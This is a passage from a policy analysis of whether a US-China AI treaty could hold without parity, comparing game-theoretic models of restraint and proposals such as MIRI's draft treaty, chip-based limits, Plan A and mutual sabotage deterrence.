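A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, because its own research does not slow down as the gap closes and it has more computing power than the leader had when making the same advances. The shortest workable window is 6.89 months, so the agreement could not hold even at the start. At half the monitoring cost, the shortest workable window falls to 3.45 months, and the agreement could hold at the start.

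A larger capability gap can make up for a smaller gap in computing power. If the follower learns nothing from the leader, the agreement can start only if the follower is at least this far behind:

| Follower's computing power, compared with the leader's | Months behind |
|---|---|
| Equal | 11.6 |
| Half | 7.3 |
| A quarter | 4.9 |

China, with about a fifth of American computing power, is much better equipped than the follower in the main example, whose own research is equivalent to what a country could do with 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. Gan also gives results for a follower whose own research runs at 0.42 times the leader's speed, equivalent to about 18 per cent of the leader's computing power. This follower starts six months behind and catches up in 7.6 months, and the agreement lasts only until month 2.5. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last into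 the second year.

If the rivals are equal in both capability and computing power, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead isn't decisive. The agreement can hold until month 12.4 if a breakout needs 12 months' worth of progress to be decisive, but it can't start if six months' worth is enough.

The agreement is harder to sustain if a race would leave the leader with a larger share of strategic control, because the follower then has less to gain from complying and cheating is more tempting. The main example assumes an even split, which puts the limit at month 18.9. The limit moves to month 10.8 if the leader would get 55 per cent, and to month 2.9 if it would get 60 per cent. If the leader would get only 45 per cent, the agreement extends to month 25.7.

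### Are close races more dangerous?

Two other models leave out treaties and predict how much risk the rivals would take in a race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), each state can trade performance for safety. When both states know each other's capabilities, the race is most dangerous if those capabilities are equal.

In their simplest case, the state with the better performance always wins. Suppose a safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0.1 to the loser. The leader's safety level is then the capability gap divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1. The leader takes every precaution at a gap of 0.9, half of them at 0.45, and none at parity.

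This makes a race between equals very dangerous, but equals also have the most to gain from an agreement. If the winner always took every precaution, the two states would receive 1.1 between them. Without an agreement, they receive nothing at parity, 0.55 at a gap of 0.45 and the full 1.1 at a gap of 0.9. A leader that is far ahead is already as safe as it can be, so it would gain nothing from a safety treaty.

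Secrecy about capabilities makes a race safer when small leads are decisive, because close rivals do not know that they are close. When luck matters more, openness is safer, because many rivals learn that they are far apart and compete less.

A close race can also be safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another working paper, models states that choose when to deploy a risky technology as they learn more about it. The most dangerous follower in this model is hostile and behind, but could still win by taking a risk.

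In one example, a state that deploys the most powerful version it can build runs an 11 per cent risk of disaster. If it knows more and deploys a version one level below its limit, the risk is 1 per cent. A desperate follower may deploy at its limit, so closing the gap can make the race safer by letting the follower get the same performance from a version it understands better. If the rivals are less hostile, or the follower's technology is too weak to win, the follower waits, and the race is safer while the gap remains.

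Stafford and colleagues disagree with Emery-Xu and colleagues mainly about what a follower can do by waiting. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a follower that waits can learn to use the technology safely and still compete. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state chooses only once, and safety always reduces performance.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The three models of restraint also make different assumptions about what the states promise and what happens when one of them cheats:

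| | What the states promise | Main effect of a larger gap | Response to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | Both pause | The leader is more likely to win | None |
| Stafford and Trager | The follower stops and the leader shares | The follower's threat to race is weaker | Both race |
| Gan | Both pause | The follower needs longer to catch up | The other side restarts if it finds out in time |

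Roussel and colleagues combine every advantage into one gap that sets the odds of winning. Gan separates the time the follower needs to catch up from each side's share of control after a race. A longer catch-up time makes a treaty easier to keep, while a smaller share for the follower makes it harder. Gan's main example gives the follower half of the control even though it has far less computing power, so the example includes the way inequality helps a treaty but omits much of the way it hurts one.

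In Roussel and colleagues' example, a follower 0.2 behind has a 12 per cent chance of winning if both states race. If Gan's follower expected only 12 per cent of the control, the shortest workable window would rise from 6.89 months to about 28. Only 12 months are available, so the agreement would fail from the start, much as it does in Roussel and colleagues' model when the loss from catastrophe is 2. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the follower must expect at least 38 per cent of the control for the agreement to begin.

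The models also differ in how they define a pause. Roussel and colleagues treat it as a handicap of 0.15, so a leader that pauses will still nearly always beat a racing follower if it is far enough ahead. Gan treats it as a complete halt, so any follower that keeps working will eventually catch up unless someone stops it. A treaty that slowed development would be closer to Roussel and colleagues' definition, and a moratorium would be closer to Gan's.

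The models also disagree about what counts as winning. Gan assumes that overtaking the leader's frozen systems is decisive. It would not be if winning meant being the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Even if a follower overtook those systems early in the 36-month pause and the leader waited until the end to restart, the leader would still build that AI first, at month 39.6.

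### Evidence that could help to decide

How much followers learn from leaders is probably the easiest of these assumptions to test. If Chinese developers match unreleased American models before anyone publishes or leaks how they work, much of their progress comes from their own research, and a leader that paused would have little time before they caught up. If Chinese progress stalls whenever American companies hold back, it depends more on learning from the leader, who would then have longer.

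The new American limits on rented computing power offer another test. A sharp slowdown in Chinese AI progress would suggest that computing power matters more than access to American ideas. But Washington is also trying to stop Chinese companies from copying American models, so the two effects may be hard to separate.

Researchers could also study whether small leads are decisive by looking at how long they last and whether they bring military or commercial gains. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a less direct sign, researchers' certainty about what it will take to succeed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast their remaining work fairly accurately, and they spent far more on the bomb and put less emphasis on safety.

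Mock inspections could measure the chance of detection. One team would try to hide a training run, and another would try to find it using only the access a treaty would allow. The result would replace one of Gan's most important assumptions with a measurement, though a real government would try harder than a test team to hide its work.

It is much harder to find out what governments expect and fear. Roussel and colleagues cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new AI safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm of a catastrophe is rising. None of these shows whether a government considers that harm two or four times as large as the value of winning, and in their example that difference determines whether parity or a gap is better for a pause. The share of control China expects to have after a race is just as hard to observe. Its demands in negotiations would give some indication, but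 it has strong reason to exaggerate how well it would do without a deal.

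## What could hold an AI treaty together without parity?

The main proposals for limiting AI rely on means such as fear of the technology, limits built into chips, threats of sabotage, or benefits that a state would lose by staying out to secure compliance. Most combine several of these. They don't require China to catch up with the United States first.

### Fear of the same disaster

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless people first learn to control it. Its draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring,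 and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

This limit is severe. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as it allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. Because better methods can produce more capable models with the same computation, the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence.

The United States and China have both already trained models above the treaty's limit, so it would not hold either country below a level that only the other had reached. Both could keep using existing AI, which would leave the United States with better models and more chips to run them. But MIRI admits that the treaty would give up the American technological lead. It justifies this by arguing that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up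 in only about six months.

Both governments have to fear the danger, though. Suppose winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement, and a state that cheats first has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Under Aarne and Petrie's formula, if that state puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, cheating is worth 0.95 times as much as the agreement, so it complies. If it puts the risk at 1 per cent, cheating is worth 1.04 times as much, so it cheats. Two equally strong states could look at the same evidence and reach opposite decisions. MIRI accepts that the political will for its treaty doesn't exist yet.

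Under the draft, each government could run its own checks on the other, alongside those of a shared technical body, so the two wouldn't have to trust each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) also argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

### Who would govern the rest?

MIRI thinks a treaty between the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up. It therefore wants almost every country to join. The coalition would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and pressure holdouts with sanctions, visa bans and chip export controls. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt the project.

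MIRI wants the governing council, which would start with only the United States and China, to stay small so that it can change the rules quickly. This gives weaker states little say over limits that would bind them for decades.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes the same training limits but a very different council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the treaty's members would elect ten more states for two-year terms. Each state on the council would have one vote, and none would have a veto. Eight votes would be enough to order an inspection of a suspected violation, so the ten elected states could send inspectors into the United States or China even if all five permanent members objected.

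That would benefit weaker states, but great powers have rarely agreed to anything like it. The draft is also harsher on outsiders, since only members could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, or the factories that make such chips.

### Sharing the lead

MIRI's draft would stop the race roughly where it stands. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a different deal, Plan A, in which the leader helps others catch up. Under this plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and dozens of companies around the world reach the frontier. Development pauses in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resumes in 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect superintelligence in 2030 without the deal.

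Plan A would make all AI research public. This amounts to a large side payment to China, which would get American methods without copying or rediscovering them. Openness would make secret Chinese progress less likely, but the United States would lose most of its lead. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as, at its most basic, an arms control deal that would give both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe.

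Each government would regulate its own companies, and the others would verify that it did. The deal would eventually cover every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Taiwan and the Netherlands would therefore be included even if they never trained a leading model.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that two sides can share an interest in avoiding disaster without having a bargain that each has reason to keep. The openness that might attract Beijing is also what Washington would find hardest to accept. Friedman reports that Plan A puts its own chance of happening at 3 to 15 per cent, and its chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. If that second risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 per cent a year.

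Plan A is also in tension with Gan's model, in which more similar rivals have less time to answer a breakout. If Plan A closes the gap, it needs another way to deter cheating, so it would let each side destroy the other's new computing power.

### Limits built into the chips

Aarne and Petrie would use the hardware itself to help verify or enforce the treaty. Each AI chip would carry a small security processor in a tamper-resistant casing. In the simpler version, the processor only produces evidence of what the chip has been doing, which other states can check. In the stricter version, it blocks forbidden work, such as training above a set size.

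Under the stricter version, no state could leave overnight, because changing the rules would need digital signatures from all the main parties. A state that could make its own chips could still leave gradually by producing some without the security processor, but the others would have time to react. No country currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, whether the leader joins an agreement depends on how likely racing is to end in catastrophe. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning joins if that risk is 20 per cent. If the risk is 10 per cent, it does not join, because racing is worth 1.08 to it and the agreement only 1. The follower would then have to offer concessions to bring it in.

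Under their formula, at a 10 per cent risk, the follower's 20 per cent chance of winning is worth only 0.27, so it could give up as much as 0.73 of the 1 it gets from the agreement and still be better off with it. The leader needs a little more than 0.08 to sign. If cheating first would raise its chance of winning to 90 per cent, it needs about 0.22 to keep complying. A much weaker follower could give up either amount, provided that it has something the leader wants. China, for example, could offer a steady supply of rare earths and stop it if the United States left.

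Strict limits may be less stable than they look. Suppose simple monitoring lets the other side respond so quickly that a state that cheats has only a 55 per cent chance of winning. Cheating is then worth 0.74, and the agreement holds. Now suppose that, under strict limits, one state secretly finds a flaw that unlocks its own chips while everyone else's stay locked. If that gives it a 90 per cent chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.22. The agreement would then hold only if both sides put the risk of catastrophe above about 26 per cent. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect monitoring alone to be more stable, unless a violation lasting only hours could be decisive.

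Both versions depend on a technology that two governments that distrust each other would both have to trust. Each government could design its own security processor, and a chip would run only if both processors authorized it, but older chips without these processors would need to be tracked separately. A government could also falsely report chips missing and use them in secret.

The follower's strongest source of leverage would be a veto. Aarne and Petrie describe a system in which each bloc can switch off much of the others' AI computing power. It is meant to let a state that is behind demand that the leader slow down or share its technology, though they don't expect anyone to use it often. The leader would much rather promise not to threaten anyone, for example by not building weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. But new threats might come from inventions that nobody had thought to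 ban, and by then the follower could be too weak to object. The follower therefore has reason to bargain early, while its military and economic power still count.

### Threatening each other's data centres

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposes a version of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival approached superintelligence. It would spy on the rival's project, then secretly sabotage training runs, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb them as a last resort. If both sides know this, neither gains much from racing ahead.

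MAIM requires both sides to be equally vulnerable to sabotage but not equally capable, because a country can cut the power to a data centre without having the best models. If the follower in Aarne and Petrie's example has a 10 per cent chance of stopping the leader's project for good, the value the leader gets from racing falls from 1.08 to 0.97, and the leader joins the treaty. Even a leader with a 95 per cent chance of winning would join if the chance of successful sabotage were about 22 per cent or more. This calculation leaves out the risk that sabotage starts a war, which would make racing worse for the leader but also make the follower's threat harder to believe.

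Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably won't work as a deterrent, partly because a government may not know when its rival is close to superintelligence and sabotage may only delay a project. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A country knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack, but no equally clear event in an AI project shows when to respond, so a government might strike too early or too late.

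A leader can also reduce its vulnerability by dispersing, hiding or burying its data centres. This would restore its reason to race, and a follower that saw the work under way might attack before it was finished.

The stronger side could also threaten the weaker side's data centres. Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, reports such a proposal from a former Obama administration official. If only the stronger side could carry out such a threat, the weaker side would have good reason to hide its data centres, which would make inspections harder to agree on. Most smaller countries couldn't threaten anyone's data centres but would still suffer from a war between the two powers.

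Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to make the threat quicker to carry out and less violent. Each side would hold switches that could disable computing power the other had added since the deal. Another option is to put new data centres where the rival can destroy them without killing anyone or attacking the owner's homeland. American ones might go to Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones to Canada.

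This would deal with part of the commitment problem. Suppose the United States has five times China's computing power when they sign, and China later catches up. If the deal collapses and both destroy everything built since signing, the ratio returns to five to one. China could not use its growth under the treaty to demand better terms, which would reassure Washington. But nobody can destroy published research, so China would keep what it had learned. Congress also seems very unlikely to approve putting America's most valuable data centres on China's border.

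### Gaining a lead, then offering terms

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies first gain a clear lead in AI, even a temporary one, rather than wait for parity. They would build quickly, secure their chip supply and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to their adversaries. The lead would bring military superiority, and the coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Eventually even its main rivals would do better by giving up the competition than by fighting a stronger opponent.

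Small countries might do fairly well out of such a deal, because medicines and growth from AI would be worth a lot to them and few have a lead to give up. But China would have to accept military inferiority in return for benefits that the coalition could later withhold, and China would then have little power to object. The same commitment problem arises whenever the weaker side has to disarm first.

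The physicist Max Tegmark objected that the coalition might not survive winning the race. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he argues that nobody knows how to control AI that outperforms humans at everything, so everyone could lose by racing to build it first. He proposes that the United States and China each impose safety standards on their own companies, since neither wants to lose control, and then work together to stop others from building dangerous systems. His objection is decisive if the race itself is the main danger, but weaker if control turns out to be fairly easy and the main danger is who holds the power.

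In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose using American strength to get a deal instead of a victory. They don't think China will sign anything that puts it permanently in second place, so both countries would have to slow down. They say the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get China to negotiate. Washington would have to be willing to withdraw the threat when China complied. If China expected the restrictions to stay whatever it did, as Iraq had reason to expect in the 1990s, it would gain nothing by agreeing.

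The threat also depends on China still needing what the United States can cut off. The American government has a reason to bargain now if it expects its control over chips to weaken, but a reason to wait if it expects to win the AI race soon.

Sharing AI models now might be more convincing than promising future benefits. Under Aarne and Petrie's scheme, the leading country could place a copy of its best model on another country's secured chips. The recipient could use the model privately but not extract it or remove its safeguards, and the leading country could not take it back. China would not have to trust the United States to keep providing that model, but it would still have to trust the United States to share the next one, since a year-old model may be worth much less.

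Access to the same model wouldn't by itself make the two countries equal. If one had five times as many chips, it could run five times as many copies. In a military crisis, that could matter as much as having a better model.

### What weaker states could gain together

On their own, most countries can only choose whose terms to accept. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a leaked State Department letter warning 35 partner countries that they can't belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. The warning turns Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, into what Stanciuc calls a loyalty test. A country that refused alone might lose access.

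Thirty-five countries that refused together would be much harder to punish, especially if they included those that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them. In return for cooperating, they could ask for guaranteed access to safe models, a vote on the rules, and a role in checking both powers. They would have to agree among themselves first, and Washington could try to split the group by offering some members better terms.

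Chip-based limits could give a bloc of smaller states a formal role. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the bloc could be one of the parties whose signatures are needed to change the rules. Suppose the three parties are the United States, China and everyone else. New rules would need all three signatures, but any two parties could extend the existing ones. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about whether to extend the rules, the smaller states would decide.

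They would have less influence over new rules. The great powers could refuse to sign, and so could the bloc, but if it did, it would be responsible for blocking a safety measure that both great powers wanted. A more cautious bloc might trade its veto for guaranteed access. Third countries could also host data centres under Plan A, but a host would need strong assurances about when and how the other side could destroy the data centres.

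### Leaving and rewriting the terms

None of these arrangements stops the balance of power from changing. Finke recommends a five-year treaty that limits training from the start. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. These would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more years or let it end.

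The size of the American lead affects what Washington would want from these conditions. Finke thinks a leader that cares most about safety and has a large lead can insist on an accurate test of whether the risk has fallen, even if that test is hard to verify. If the follower were close behind, the leader would put more weight on conditions that everyone can verify.

The gap could shift a lot in five years. Suppose the treaty limits the size of training runs but not the number of chips, and the United States begins with five times China's computing power and doubles its stock every year. The table shows the US advantage if export controls fail and China doubles its own stock every 8 months, and if they work and doubling takes China 18 months.

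| Years since signing | China doubles every 8 months | China doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 1 | 7.9 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.9 to 1 | 15.9 to 1 |

In the first case, China has slightly more computing power than the United States by the time the treaty comes up for renewal. In the second, it has about a sixteenth as much as the United States. Either way, the state that has gained could refuse to extend the treaty unless it got better terms. Finke suggests that the next phase could need approval from only a chosen group of members, but a great power left out of that group would have little reason to accept the result.

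More frequent revision would keep each change smaller. The companion draft to the MIRI treaty lets the head of its agency tighten a training limit immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days, after which the council must approve the change. Rules built into chips might last three months before they need renewing. But with such short intervals, a government could threaten to block every renewal, and developers would always be preparing for the limits to end.

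Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal is short by diplomatic standards. Only about 28 per cent of the notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements were shorter. The withdrawal clause is meant for when an outsider is catching up, but members could use it against each other. A member that already has the chips could prepare during the notice period and begin a forbidden training run the day it ended, and so could its rivals. The notice would prevent a surprise but would not reduce any advantage in chips.

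If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is an odd precedent, since Japan ended it by giving the notice it required. Without a lawful exit, a state that has grown stronger and no longer accepts a treaty's terms may cheat or leave anyway. A government that fears being trapped may also refuse to sign, and a follower that expects to catch up has the most reason to fear this.
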